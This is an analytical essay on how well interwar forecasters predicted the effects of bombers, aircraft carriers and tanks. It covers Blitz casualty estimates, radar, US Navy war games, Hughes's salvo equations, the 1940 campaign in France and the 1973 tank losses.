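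Daily tonnage still mattered to hospital planners, because hospitals have to treat each week's casualties as they arrive. *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdon Cities*, compiled from German records, lists about 30,600 tons for the major night raids between 7 September 1940 and 16 May 1941. That is an average of 121 tons a day, a fifth of the forecast. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* (2008) makes the same comparison with the more pessimistic official figures of 1938–39, which included 3,500 tons on the first day. The attack officials feared was about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940–41, but would have caused only about ten times as many casualties as all the bombing of Britain during the war.

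The tonnage record is uncertain. For seven heavy raids, German claims are 2.7 times higher than British estimates. If the German numbers are right, each ton hurt even fewer people, and the casualty rate was an even bigger source of error.

### Why the estimate got worse

By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton had come from, but they kept multiplying each new tonnage estimate by it. In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department replaced it with 72, because 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. This wartime evidence made the forecast less accurate, because a few severe raids on one crowded city were a poor sample of what an air force would do over months.

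A simple baseline, the nationwide casualty rate from the First World War, would have been more accurate. That rate, 16 casualties per ton, falls inside the range that Titmuss later found for large cities, though this is partly luck because it included bombs that fell in less crowded places. With the same tonnage, it would have given a forecast of 576,000 casualties, about three times too high rather than ten times.

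The Air Staff's earlier estimate of tonnage was also closer. In 1934 it put the maximum at 150 tons a day, much nearer the average during the Blitz than the 644 tons it chose three years later. United Press Association's *Aerial Attacks* reports that in November 1937 Samuel Hoare, the home secretary, warned of about 300 tons a day, as much as had fallen on Britain in the whole of the previous war. His public figure was also more accurate than the Air Staff's secret 644. The Germans did exceed 300 tons on heavy nights. *Notable Night Attacks on United Kingdom Cities*, which also uses German records, lists 449 aircraft dropping 503 tons of high explosive on Coventry on 14 November 1940. That is 1.1 tons per aircraft, close to the 1.3 tons that the Air Staff's figures imply. The staff had estimated the load per aircraft well but overestimated how often the Germans could send so many, even though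 the Germans had captured airfields in France that were much closer than the German bases the planners had in mind.

Part of the gap exists because the government acted on its forecast. It moved children out of the cities and distributed shelters, and both saved lives. Titmuss also defends the officials by arguing that they had a duty to prepare for the worst. That is a good reason to plan for 1.8 million casualties as one possibility, but it doesn't explain why planners didn't also have a central estimate.

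British planners had studied bombing for 15 years, but they missed the problem of homelessness. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms, but nobody had prepared properly for people who survived and had nowhere to live. A ton of high explosive on a built-up area destroyed about ten houses and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable. For every civilian who died, 35 lost the use of their homes, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless for some period. The scored lists don't count false negatives of this kind.

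By Titmuss's averages, the 20 tons of bombs that Douhet thought would annihilate a district would have destroyed about 200 houses in a British city and killed 80 to 100 people.

In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood calculated what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. Titmuss found that, by British count, only 330 bombers attacked the city that November, with half the bombs that Bernal had assumed. A government history nevertheless claimed that the raid had "exactly confirmed" their result. The scientists had not mentioned homelessness, and if the total damage did match their forecast, they had underestimated the damage per ton by half.

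### Civilian morale

The expected attack was called the "knock-out blow". Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008) describes a widespread assumption that mass panic would force Britain to surrender within days or weeks. The knock-out blow was an aerial version of the decisive first blow that Freedman found throughout writing on future war.

A government committee endorsed the idea in 1924, when it concluded that the effect of bombing on morale would far exceed the physical damage. *Air Raid Casualties in the First World War* (2015) connects this conclusion to concern about how many Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations, as many as 300,000 on one night in February 1918. But going underground during an air raid is sensible, especially when the government has built no shelters. Titmuss went through thousands of official papers and found almost no basis for the fear of collapse except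 instinct.

Experts outside government were even more pessimistic. In 1938 a group of leading London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Based on the government's figures, this meant three to four million cases of panic and hysteria in the first six months. The head of London's police wanted 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds expected to leave the city. According to The Spectator (1950), when the bombing came, psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted and officials had to coax people into leaving.

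Germany was a harsher test because it was bombed far more heavily than Britain. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed German civilians and studied captured records. It found that bombing left people tired, depressed and less confident of victory, but that they kept working efficiently as long as they had somewhere to work. The Survey attributed this partly to the power of a police state. Douhet was right that bombing would make civilians miserable, but wrong that they would, or could, demand that their government end the war.

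The Survey's evidence from Japan is more favorable to Douhet. Nearly two-thirds of the civilians its staff interviewed said that before the surrender they had reached a point where they could not go on with the war, most often because of air attack. But the emperor and a handful of leaders decided to surrender without consulting civilians.

The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed about 600,000 civilians in Europe during the entire war. The Committee of Imperial Defence had feared that it would kill that many people in Britain alone in 60 days.

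### Could anyone have foreseen radar in 1932?

Douhet's ratio of 20 to one and Baldwin's cubic miles of cloud both depend on defenders not knowing where the bombers are. A fighter pilot who can see half a mile in every direction covers about half a cubic mile, so watching 100 cubic miles at once takes around 190 fighters. If someone on the ground can narrow the bomber's position to two cubic miles, four fighters are enough.

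In 1940 British controllers used radar, which locates an aircraft by the radio waves it reflects, to track German raids. They combined this information with reports from observers on the ground and directed pilots by radio. Squadrons could wait on their airfields until a raid approached, so the defenders did not need an equal force at every possible target. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, called the Battle of Britain an outright victory for the defence over attackers who were following Douhet's precepts "quite literally". That overstates how closely the Germans followed Douhet, since they had many lighter bombers with fighter escorts and spent weeks attacking airfields before they turned to London. The battle still contradicted Douhet's claim that no such defence was possible.

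The physics needed to detect aircraft by radio was already known in 1932. The German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer had detected ships by radio echo in 1904. Researchers for the US Navy noticed in 1930 that aircraft reflected radio signals, and engineers at the British Post Office recorded the same effect around the time of Baldwin's speech. The British also knew they needed early warning, and were building huge concrete mirrors on the Kent coast to catch the sound of approaching engines. But nobody had a device that could measure how far away an aircraft was, or a system for getting that information to pilots in time. Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins first showed the Air Ministry in February 1935 that radio could detect a bomber, after an official had asked whether radio waves could serve as a death ray.

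A well-informed forecaster in 1932 might reasonably have given a one-in-five chance that someone would find a much better way to detect aircraft within ten years, but the working network of 1940 would have been very hard to predict. Air & Space Forces Magazine defends Baldwin because no effective defence existed when he spoke. This is fair, but he said "always", which ruled out an effective defence in the future as well.

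Government secrecy then made the question harder for people outside government, who could read about new bombers in the newspapers but not about the most important response to them. In March 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, whether anything had disproved his claim. Hansard's *Air Defence* records that he cited "valuable progress" and declined to give details.

The contest between bombers and defenders continued after radar. The Germans switched to bombing by night, when a controller could bring a fighter close to a bomber but the pilot still couldn't see it. They made 71 major raids on London in just over eight months, and Baldwin's forecast was fairly accurate for those nights.

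### Accuracy and losses over Germany

British bombers also switched to night raids after heavy losses in daylight, and most could not find their targets. In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant, examined more than 600 photographs taken by bombers on recent raids. Of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's smoky main industrial region, the figure was one in ten.

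Before the war, the Air Ministry had expected German crews to aim far better, with 27 aircraft at 20,000 feet putting their bombs into a square a quarter of a mile wide. A circle with a radius of five miles covers more than 1,200 times that area. *The Blitz* gives an idea of the effect on deaths. In 1940 and 1941 the Royal Air Force dropped 50,000 tonnes of bombs, mainly on Germany, and killed about 4,950 Germans. At the rate British planners had assumed for London, the same tonnage would have killed over 800,000.

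The Air Force adapted by aiming at whole cities. Lancaster Archive's *Bomber Command Operational Statistics* (2008) shows that the tonnage aimed at industrial towns rose from 137 in 1940 to 12,339 in 1941 and 184,688 in 1944. Bombers eventually did enormous damage, but British crews did it by giving up the accuracy their commanders had first counted on.

The Americans continued to bomb by day and to follow the Tactical School's theory. On 14 October 1943 they sent 291 bombers to the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, without escorts for most of the way, and lost 60 of them. Most of the bombers had got through, so in a narrow sense the prediction came true. But an air force has to make repeated raids with the bombers that return. If it loses 5% of them on each raid, about half of the original force is left after 14 raids, compared with only three raids if it loses 20%. The Americans stopped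 making deep raids without escorts.

J. B. S. Haldane, a British biologist who had watched air raids in Spain, warned in *ARP* (1938) against thinking of defence as all or nothing. His example was a gas mask. No mask would keep its wearer alive in a room full of pure phosgene, but a mask would protect against one part in a thousand, which could kill an unprotected person in a single breath. The claim that "the bomber will always get through" can lead to the same mistake, because a defence that stops one bomber in five can defeat a bombing campaign.

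The Schweinfurt raids also tested the idea of attacking a vital part of an economy. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on ball bearings had measurably reduced essential German war production. Manufacturers drew on stocks, moved machinery, redesigned equipment to use fewer bearings and bought more from Sweden. The instructors had studied what an economy needed, but not how quickly its managers could work around a shortage.

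### The best case for the forecasters

Within months of Schweinfurt, the Americans had fighters with enough fuel to escort bombers deep into Germany. The fighters shot down German pilots faster than Germany could train replacements, and from the spring of 1944 the bombers did get through in daylight. In May the bombers began a sustained attack on synthetic oil plants. According to the Survey, German aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. The Tactical School was right that an industrial economy had vital parts and that bombers could destroy them, but it had picked some of the wrong targets and dismissed the escort fighter that made the campaign possible.

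Douhet deserves some credit for this too, since he had said that everything depended on winning command of the air first. Richard Kohn and Joseph Harahan, who introduced a 1983 reprint of his work, write that he greatly overestimated the destruction a ton of bombs would cause, underestimated defences and said almost nothing about which targets to choose. They also quote Brodie, who wrote in 1953 that Douhet's insights were more impressive than his failures and that his ideas had become more valid since his death.

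Brodie was writing after Hiroshima, where one aircraft with one bomb had destroyed most of a city. This made Douhet's conclusions look far more plausible, and theorists of nuclear deterrence later built on similar ones. But it's hard to give Douhet much credit, because he had reasoned from explosives, incendiaries and gas, which did not have the effects he predicted. A planner who followed him in 1939 would have been wrong for six years about what bombers could achieve, and then right only because of nuclear fission, which was discovered eight years after Douhet died.

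The forecasters could also object that the war was a sample of one. Germany never built a large fleet of heavy bombers, and it dropped no gas on British cities. If German leaders had decided differently, the death toll in London might have been much closer to what officials had feared. One war is enough to refute absolute claims such as "always" and "no defence is possible", but it can't establish how often people overestimate new weapons. The bomber is also a biased example for that question, since historians return to it because the predictions about it were so dramatic.

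## Forecasts about the aircraft carrier, and the games that tested them

The American airmen who planned to bomb German industry had no way to test their theory before the war. Naval officers, who were arguing in the same years about what aircraft would do to fleets, could test their ideas on a game floor and then at sea. Many of their records survive.

### Mitchell, Sims and the majority

Billy Mitchell, a US Army general, wanted an independent air force like Britain's and claimed that aircraft had made surface fleets obsolete. His publicity campaign forced the Navy into a joint trial in the summer of 1921, in which bombers attacked warships that Germany had surrendered. The trial culminated in the sinking of the battleship *Ostfriesland* by seven 2,000-pound bombs, which damaged its hull underwater without a direct hit (Horwood and Price 2021, *A Fundamental Weapon*).

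The trial showed that bombers could sink a ship, a point about performance that the Navy had hardly disputed. The ship lay at anchor with no crew to steer it, shoot back or pump out water, so the sinking was weak evidence of how bombers would fare against a fleet at sea. Mitchell's crews also kept bombing past an agreed point, so the Navy lost its chance to inspect the damage. The joint Army and Navy board noted that, as far as it knew, no aircraft big enough to carry such a bomb had yet flown from a ship.

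William Sims, the admiral who ran the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, made a different case. *Carrier Evolution V* (MacDonald, 1962) quotes him as a sceptic in 1909, agreeing with one of the Wright brothers that nobody could hit anything by dropping a projectile from a flying machine. In February 1921 he told a congressional committee that the carrier might become a capital ship, the kind around which a navy builds its battle fleet, and a stronger one than the battleship. He argued that a carrier was faster, so it could stay out of range of a battleship's guns while its aircraft attacked. He also argued that destroyers could block an attack by other destroyers, but torpedo planes could fly around them and come in from several sides at once.

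Sims made this forecast on the condition that the navy spend money on better torpedoes and on aircraft to carry them. Torpedoes still tended to break when they hit the water. He described his view as a bet on American engineers.

Most senior officers expected carriers to scout for the battleships and report where their shells were landing. The joint board kept the battleship as the main capital ship, though it called the carrier essential to an efficient fleet. This was a reasonable forecast for the 1920s, because naval aircraft could not yet carry enough bombs for a serious strike. Sims was right about the 1940s, and much of his disagreement with the other officers was about timing.

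Mitchell's record is mixed. In December 1941, land-based Japanese bombers sank two British capital ships under way at sea, much as he would have expected. But fleets did not become obsolete, and the US Navy crossed the Pacific with mostly ship-based aircraft.

### How the Newport games worked

Sims told the committee that the college would settle the argument with war games. Students split into two sides, Blue (the United States) and an enemy, usually Orange (Japan) or Red (Britain). They played strategic games on charts and tactical ones with model ships on a floor. Norman Friedman, a naval analyst, explained in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026) that each side was free to ruin the other's plan. He thinks British and probably Japanese games were closer to rehearsals, in which officers carried out their own plan and then asked what might go wrong.

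The staff worked out losses from a rule book, which in 1923 had 110 pages covering gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines, aircraft and communications. Each model ship had values for strength, speed and gunnery based on what the college knew about the real ship. Umpires calculated the damage after each move, and a damaged ship fought less well in the next one. By the 1930s they could take 57 minutes to adjudicate three minutes of battle. The rules deliberately left out lucky hits, so Friedman says the British battlecruiser *Hood*, which blew up in action in 1941, would not have blown up in a Newport game.

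The rules for aircraft were looser. Harris Lanning, who directed tactics at the college, let students use aircraft almost as they liked, provided they kept to the limits that aviators had set. Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, describes a game at the end of 1923 in which Blue had five carriers and Red had four. Blue launched 200 aircraft at the Red fleet and damaged Red's carriers and one battleship. At the time, the US Navy did not yet have a carrier ready for operations.

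The players learned that carriers fight differently from battleships. Battleships fire in a steady stream and shift their guns to the surviving enemy ships as others drop out. A carrier's aircraft arrive all at once, in what the players came to see as a pulse, and then have to fly home, refuel and rearm. So the number of aircraft a carrier could launch together mattered most, and the first target should be the enemy's carriers.

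A 1925 game against Britain shows how the majority view began to weaken in play. Both sides planned to use their aircraft mainly for scouting and spotting. They had about the same number of aircraft, but Blue's were on two large carriers and Red's were on six smaller ones. When the umpires stopped the game after 87 moves, bombs had wrecked both of Blue's flight decks, while all six Red carriers were still working. Red's battleships could then hit targets beyond the horizon, because only Red had aircraft left to correct their aim. The air battle had become critical even though no carrier had sunk and guns were still doing most of the damage.

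The college staff concluded from a single game that the Navy should build several small carriers. One game was weak evidence for that advice. But by 1933 Ernest King, who later commanded the Navy in World War II, wanted to leave small carriers out of the initial plans. The United States used both large and small carriers in that war.

### The Langley and the Panama Canal

Joseph Reeves studied at Newport in 1923, ran its tactics department, and went to sea in 1925 with the *Langley*, the Navy's first carrier. The *Langley* could operate only 14 aircraft, which made it a poor weapon if the size of the strike mattered most. Reeves pushed his crews to launch and land aircraft faster. He and his officers began parking aircraft on the deck, worked out how best to use arresting cables, and invented crash barriers, which stop an aircraft that misses the cables before it hits those parked ahead.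 Within a year the *Langley* could operate 48 aircraft.

A forecaster who had carefully measured the *Langley* in early 1925 would have underestimated the same ship's striking power a year later by a factor of more than three, because the crew's working methods had been limiting it.

The Navy also held large exercises called Fleet Problems every year from 1923 to 1940, with real ships on two sides. Staff from the college at Newport often served as umpires and took the results back with them. When the Navy lacked a ship, it used another vessel or an imaginary one instead. MacDonald, in *Flattops in the War Games*, dates the *Langley*'s first appearance to the fifth Problem, in 1925.

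In the ninth, Reeves took the new carrier *Saratoga* away from its battle fleet to attack the Panama Canal. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, he closed to within 140 miles and began launching 70 aircraft at 5:48 a.m. on 26 January 1929. They reached two sets of locks at about seven and caught the defenders completely by surprise, even though a cruiser that had been ordered to change sides and escort the *Saratoga* was still passing information to the defenders, against the rules. The umpires declared the locks destroyed and the canal unusable, and ruled that the defenders had shot down none of the attacking aircraft.

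The Time article *Army Navy Canal Destroyed* puts the number of aircraft at 45. It also notes that the defenders might have sunk the *Saratoga* before its aircraft returned, and the defenders did later catch the ship within range of their guns.

The exercise was good evidence that a fast carrier could slip past a defending fleet and launch a large strike. It did not test whether the bombs of 1929 could wreck a canal lock, because the umpires ruled that they had. The commander of the raiding force was persuaded anyway, and predicted that the Navy would come to accept Reeves's plan for a powerful, mobile force built around a carrier.

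### The salvo equation

The reasoning about pulses can be written as arithmetic. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, published the equations in a 1986 book and developed them further for missile warfare. Wills (2022) calls them a standard way to understand fights with cruise missiles at sea. In the version that Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives, when fleets A and B each fire one salvo, their losses are:

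ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

ΔA = (βB − a₃A) / a₁

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A, B | Number of ships in each fleet |
| ΔA, ΔB | Ships of each fleet that the other side's salvo puts out of action |
| α, β | Well-aimed missiles that each ship of A, or of B, fires |
| a₃, b₃ | Well-aimed enemy missiles that each ship of A, or of B, destroys |
| a₁, b₁ | Hits needed to put one ship of A, or of B, out of action |

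A negative answer means no losses, and a fleet can't lose more ships than it has.

For the carrier battles of 1942, Hughes uses a simpler form in which one carrier's aircraft, after all losses and misses, put one enemy carrier out of action. Suppose A has three carriers and B has two. If A strikes first, B loses both carriers and A loses none. If B strikes first, A is left with one carrier against two. If both strikes are in the air at once, B loses both carriers and A loses two of its three. With guns of equal quality, A would have lost only about three-quarters of one ship, because B's fire would have weakened as its ships were hit. Aircraft already on their way to the target can still attack after their carrier is lost.

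Missile defence makes the result much more sensitive. Suppose fleets A and B have three ships each. Every ship can destroy 18 incoming missiles, and two hits put it out of action. Each of B's ships fires 20 well-aimed missiles.

| Well-aimed missiles per A ship | Who fires first | A loses | B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Both together | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | A | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | B | 3 | 0 |
| 18 | A | 3 | 0 |

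In the second row, A's salvo puts (60 − 54) / 2 = 3 ships out of action, so B cannot fire back. In the last row, A's aim is 10% worse, so its salvo puts (54 − 54) / 2 = 0 ships out of action, and B's reply disables all three of A's ships. A forecaster who knew the size of both fleets, the quality of their defences and who would fire first could still have picked the wrong winner because of a 10% error about A's aim.

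Tougher ships make the outcome less extreme. If each ship could take four hits, A's first salvo in the second row would put 1.5 ships out of action instead of three. Hughes thinks modern navies have neglected toughness, although it depends less than any other quality on how a particular battle unfolds.

Thomas Beall, a student of Hughes, tested the models on 14 battles from the two world wars. He found them a fair representation when he entered what had actually happened, such as which ships fired, for how long and how often they hit. Hughes writes that without those inputs, the predictive power of any such model is "nil", however detailed it is.

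The carrier war also shows how the inputs can change. Before it, naval airmen expected one carrier's aircraft to destroy more than one enemy carrier. In the four big carrier battles of 1942 they destroyed about one, and 13 of the 23 carriers engaged were put out of action. The airmen had exaggerated, but by much less than the planners who forecast the bombing of London. By 1944 American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that the simple form of Hughes's model no longer fitted, and he had to add the terms for defence.

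### Why three navies used carriers differently

In 1921, Britain's navy would have ranked first in the world for technology. Britain had invented the carrier in 1918, and Sims told Congress that British carriers and naval aircraft were far ahead of American ones. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that the Royal Navy, as the world's best user of battleships, at first saw the carrier as a way to supply them with spotter planes, while the American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield.

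The political scientist Michael Horowitz had set out a general theory of such differences in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that who adopts an innovation depends on how much money and how much organisational change it requires. The money depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational change depends on how far a force has to alter its training, its careers and its idea of its purpose. When an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich powers adopt it and extend their lead. When it is cheap but disruptive, newer or more flexible organisations can overtake them. Carrier warfare was both expensive and disruptive, so few navies mastered it.

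The financial half of this theory is easy to use in advance. In 1921 anyone could have listed the countries able to afford a carrier fleet. The organisational half is harder, because battleship officers dominated all three navies and a forecaster would have had to guess in which navy they would give way. But there was one clear sign of trouble in Britain, which had handed its naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force in 1918. In a 1925 briefing pack, the US Navy complained that the captain of a British carrier had no authority over the flyers on his own ship. The US Navy was then fighting to keep its own aircraft, so it had every reason to exaggerate, but the warning was sound.

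The contrast with Britain can also be overstated. In November 1940 British carrier aircraft crippled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto, so the Royal Navy did not use aircraft only as spotters. Friedman believes the British gamed little and treated aircraft as an extra, but he admits that his attempt to compare their games with the American ones did not go well.

Japan is the more disputed case. Owen Daniels, in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, argues that its naval hierarchy failed to see the carrier's value relative to the battleship, citing how few carriers Japan built after losing at Midway in 1942. Horowitz's description fits the early war better. Japan sent six carriers together against Pearl Harbor, a larger version of what Reeves had done at Panama. Japan probably built so few carriers after Midway more because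 its industry was limited than because its navy undervalued them.

Daniels also thinks luck mattered. Pearl Harbor took many American battleships out of the war and arguably forced the Navy to rely on its carriers. Horwood and Price think the games had made that change easier for its officers. Both can be true, but American commanders still adopted the new way of fighting partly because an enemy had removed the alternative, which no study of the US Navy's own organisation could have predicted.

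Horowitz applies the theory to AI, which he compares to electricity or the combustion engine. If the useful military versions stay close to commercial products, he expects them to spread quickly and early adopters to lose their lead. If they depend on secret military research or huge amounts of computing power, he expects rich states to keep an advantage for longer. Daniels adds that the carrier is an imperfect guide, because it was a single weapon belonging to one service, while AI has uses in every service and private companies do much of its development.

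### Did the games foresee everything except the kamikaze?

Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet during the war, had studied at the Naval War College in Newport in 1922–23. In October 1960 he said that officers had played the war with Japan there in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", except the kamikaze, Japanese pilots who crashed their aircraft into ships. John Scott Logel, who teaches at the college, told the Hoover Institution that the familiar wording developed in letters between the college and Nimitz after he retired. The remark is a former student's generous recollection, and nobody listed the forecasts before the war.

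Some of the evidence supports him. In his 1923 thesis Nimitz wrote that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would have to refuel at sea or capture bases on the way, and it did both. The 1933 game was even more useful. Until then the Navy had planned to sail straight to the Philippines and relieve Manila. Captain Van Auken, who evaluated the games, noticed that Blue usually won the big battle but finished it with most of its battleships holed below the waterline. The nearest dry docks were thousands of miles away, while the Japanese could go home for repairs. Manila had also fallen before the fleet could arrive. He reported this to the chief of naval operations, and the Navy changed its plan to an advance by stages, which is how it fought the war.

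This is probably the main reason that Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, judges the games' contribution enormous and perhaps decisive. The Navy already knew how ships took damage and where its docks were, so Van Auken needed no secret intelligence. But nobody had combined these facts until the game required players to keep following the fleet after its victory.

Other evidence contradicts Nimitz. The American players expected to fight Japan alone, and did not foresee that it would attack the British and Dutch colonies in the same campaign. In the night battles around the Solomon Islands in 1942, Japanese torpedoes repeatedly beat American cruisers that relied on their guns. Hughes cites a study which found that pre-war games and exercises had served the Navy badly by concentrating on long-range gunnery in daylight, but Friedman says night torpedo attacks were common in the games.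 The two accounts are compatible, because the players did not know how good the Japanese torpedoes were and so practised night attacks using the wrong figures for them.

American torpedoes were a surprise too. For the first year and a half of the war they often hit Japanese ships without exploding, as Tom Spahr, a US Army officer, writes in the Army War College's War Room. Firing more live torpedoes would have exposed this fault, but playing more games at Newport would not have, because the rules of the games set how well torpedoes worked.

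The number of games also weakens Nimitz's claim. If officers play a war hundreds of times, some game will resemble almost anything that happens later. That helps an admiral react quickly, but it isn't a forecast unless someone said beforehand which versions were likely. In one exercise in the early 1930s, carrier aircraft successfully raided the fleet at Pearl Harbor, but the Japanese attack in 1941 still caught the fleet there by surprise.

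People who write a game's rules may have a stake in the result. After the Washington treaty of 1922 limited the size of navies, Sims used game results to argue that the United States had made a bad deal. Friedman found that Sims had overstated the power of British guns, and that the American fleet did rather better with the correct figures. Spahr believes that the rules also favoured the battleship by overrating its guns and air defences and underrating aircraft and torpedoes. Spahr gives no figures, and the 1923 and 1925 games suggest that any such bias was not strong enough to hide what carriers could do.

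The enemy's behaviour was the hardest thing to write rules for. Americans played the Japanese side and, according to Friedman, made the decisions Americans would make. The description of the Japanese side listed fanatical bravery, but no player had Japanese pilots deliberately crash into ships. Players also missed how little effort the Japanese put into protecting their ships and controlling damage. A classmate playing a foreign government can only supply behaviour that seems plausible to them, and the same limit applies to language models, which have played governments in some recent crisis games.

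Exercises at sea corrected some of these faults, because real aircraft had to find real ships, but they had their own limits. A naval officer told Friedman that a full-scale exercise has to give everyone something to do, so the two fleets can't be allowed to miss each other. Fleets could miss each other in games played on the game floor. In one game from the mid-1930s, the American fleet slipped away to the north, and the Japanese commander spent weeks of game time searching an empty ocean for it.

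## Forecasts about the tank, from 1918 to Ukraine

Officers who wrote about the future of the tank after 1918 had an advantage over the naval aviators of 1921, because they had already seen their weapon in battle. J. F. C. Fuller, chief staff officer of the British Tank Corps, completed Plan 1919 in May 1918. Under the plan, heavy tanks would pin down the German front line while fast ones drove past it to attack the headquarters in the rear. Fuller later compared the attack on headquarters to paralysing a boxer's brain instead of pummelling his body.

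Like Future Combat Systems eighty years later, the plan depended on a machine that nobody had yet built. It required a tank that could reach 20 miles an hour, almost three times the speed of any British tank of the time, according to History of War's *Medium D tank*. The war ended before the tank was ready, and the army later cancelled it.

### Small armies of machines

Fuller went much further in his book *Tanks in the Great War*. *The Next War*, a 1920 newspaper article about the book, quotes him as saying he had believed in conscription until he served with tanks, and now wanted an army of a few men with powerful machines. He thought weapons made up 99% of victory. He predicted that trenches would become useless, land battles would resemble naval ones, and infantrymen would have to get into tanks. He claimed that one £10,000 tank could win a colonial war that normally cost £2 million.

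Basil Liddell Hart, a former infantry officer who became Britain's best-known military journalist, argued in 1925 that tanks, aircraft and gas would let a small professional force break an enemy's will without another slaughter like that of 1914–18. By the late 1930s he believed the defence had become so strong that Britain should avoid sending a large army to France. His reputation for having foreseen the German victory in France in 1940 rests on his earlier work. He also promoted that reputation himself by asking the German general Heinz Guderian to add a paragraph crediting him to the English edition of Guderian's memoirs. The German edition lacks that paragraph.

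Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant-colonel, proposed in 1934 that France build a professional force of 100,000 men around six armoured divisions. Left-wing politicians and the general staff objected for reasons that had little to do with how well tanks worked. The politicians feared that the force might turn on the republic, and the general staff did not want to split the army in two.

By contrast, French regulations tied most tanks to the pace of the infantry, and Douglas Haig, who had commanded the British armies in France, said in 1925 that aircraft and tanks were only accessories to the man and the horse. People now quote Haig as a joke, and he was wrong about cavalry. But the German army took more than 600,000 horses into the Soviet Union in 1941, mostly to pull guns and wagons, and infantry remained the largest fighting arm of every major army in the war.

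### May and June 1940

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940 with about 2,440 tanks, against about 4,200 for France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands combined. Historians' totals vary with the reserves they include, but the Allied total is usually higher.

Many of the Allied tanks were also better. About 60% of the German tanks were Panzer Is and IIs, light models armed only with machine guns or a 20 mm cannon. The table compares the two main heavier German models with the two best French ones.

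| Tank | Main guns | Thickest armour | Men in turret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panzer III | 37 mm | 30 mm | 3 |
| Panzer IV | 75 mm, short barrel | 30 mm | 3 |
| Somua S35 | 47 mm | 47 mm | 1 |
| Char B1 bis | 75 mm in hull, 47 mm in turret | 60 mm | 1 |

On 16 May, in the village of Stonne, a single Char B1 destroyed 13 German tanks and survived 140 hits. Yet by 20 May the Germans had reached the Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

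The last column of the table explains part of this. In a French turret, one man had to command the tank and load, aim and fire the gun. Most French tanks had no radio, while nearly every German tank had at least a receiver, so German commanders could redirect a whole unit during a fight.

The placement of the tanks mattered even more. Seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions, with about 1,700 tanks, went through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that French generals did not expect a large armoured force to cross quickly. They met some of France's weakest divisions. The best French mobile units had driven north into Belgium, and many other French tanks were in separate battalions supporting the infantry. The Germans had fewer tanks overall but far more where they broke through.

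Tanks did not make the breakthrough alone, either. On 13 May German infantry and engineers crossed the river Meuse in rubber boats after hours of bombing, and the tanks followed over a bridge. Fuller had expected amphibious tanks to make water obstacles useless.

A careful observer in 1939 could have learned about the radios and the turrets by watching exercises. The route was much harder to predict, because Germany settled on it only in February 1940, three months before the attack. Most German planners still expected a long war of attrition in France and the Low Countries. A forecaster would have needed to know how both armies would use their tanks, and in 1939 Germany had not yet decided how to use its own.

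### What the rest of the war confirmed

Fuller's 1920 book is specific enough to check against events up to 1945.

| What Fuller expected | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Within about three years, a tank could do 15 mph instead of five | Performance | British Vickers Medium tanks did about 15 mph from the mid-1920s |
| Tanks would attack headquarters and leave the army in front leaderless | Employment | In 1940 German tanks moved faster than French commanders could issue orders, though few attacked headquarters directly |
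| Infantry would have to fight from inside tanks | Employment | Most infantry still fought on foot, and tanks needed their protection |
| Infantry could not carry a weapon able to stop a well-armoured tank | Response | By 1943 infantry had hand-held anti-tank rockets, as well as mines and towed guns |
| 1% of a country's people or fewer would do the fighting | Effect | Germany called up about 17 million men, roughly a fifth of its population |
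| Small wars would disappear | Effect | They did not |

His best forecasts were about the tank itself and how forces might use it to move. In the summer of 1944, Soviet tank armies advanced more than 300 miles in about six weeks. Radio made such advances controllable, and its role was also foreseeable after trials in 1931, in which a British tank brigade manoeuvred on spoken radio orders.

The all-tank force did badly. In June 1941 British armour in the Egyptian desert attacked German anti-tank guns without enough infantry or artillery to suppress them, and lost about 90 tanks in three days. The next year the British replaced one of the two tank brigades in each armoured division with infantry. *Tanks*, a history from the military publisher Osprey, credits the German armoured divisions' success to the mix of arms they built around the tank.

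The hope that tanks would make wars short and limit losses failed most completely. Ben Connable, a retired US Marine officer, wants American officers to give up the idea of *blitzkrieg*, or lightning war. In his book *Ground Combat*, which Antonio Salinas reviewed for the Modern War Institute, he argues that blitzkrieg was a myth that contributed to Germany's defeat. Germany tried to repeat its victory over France by invading the Soviet Union in 1941. According to official Russian figures, Soviet forces began the war that followed with 22,600 tanks and self-propelled guns, lost about 96,500, and finished with 35,200.

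An army can lose its whole tank fleet four times over and still want more tanks, which is a useful baseline for judging later claims that the tank is obsolete.

### "The tank is dead", 1973

In October 1973 Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with Saggers, Soviet anti-tank missiles that the gunner steered through a thin trailing wire. Israeli tanks counterattacked with little infantry or artillery support. Within about a day, one Israeli division in Sinai had around 110 of its 290 tanks still in action. By common estimates, Israel lost about 400 tanks outright in the war and repaired several hundred more, while Egypt and Syria lost about 2,250. Many commentators decided that the tank was obsolete.

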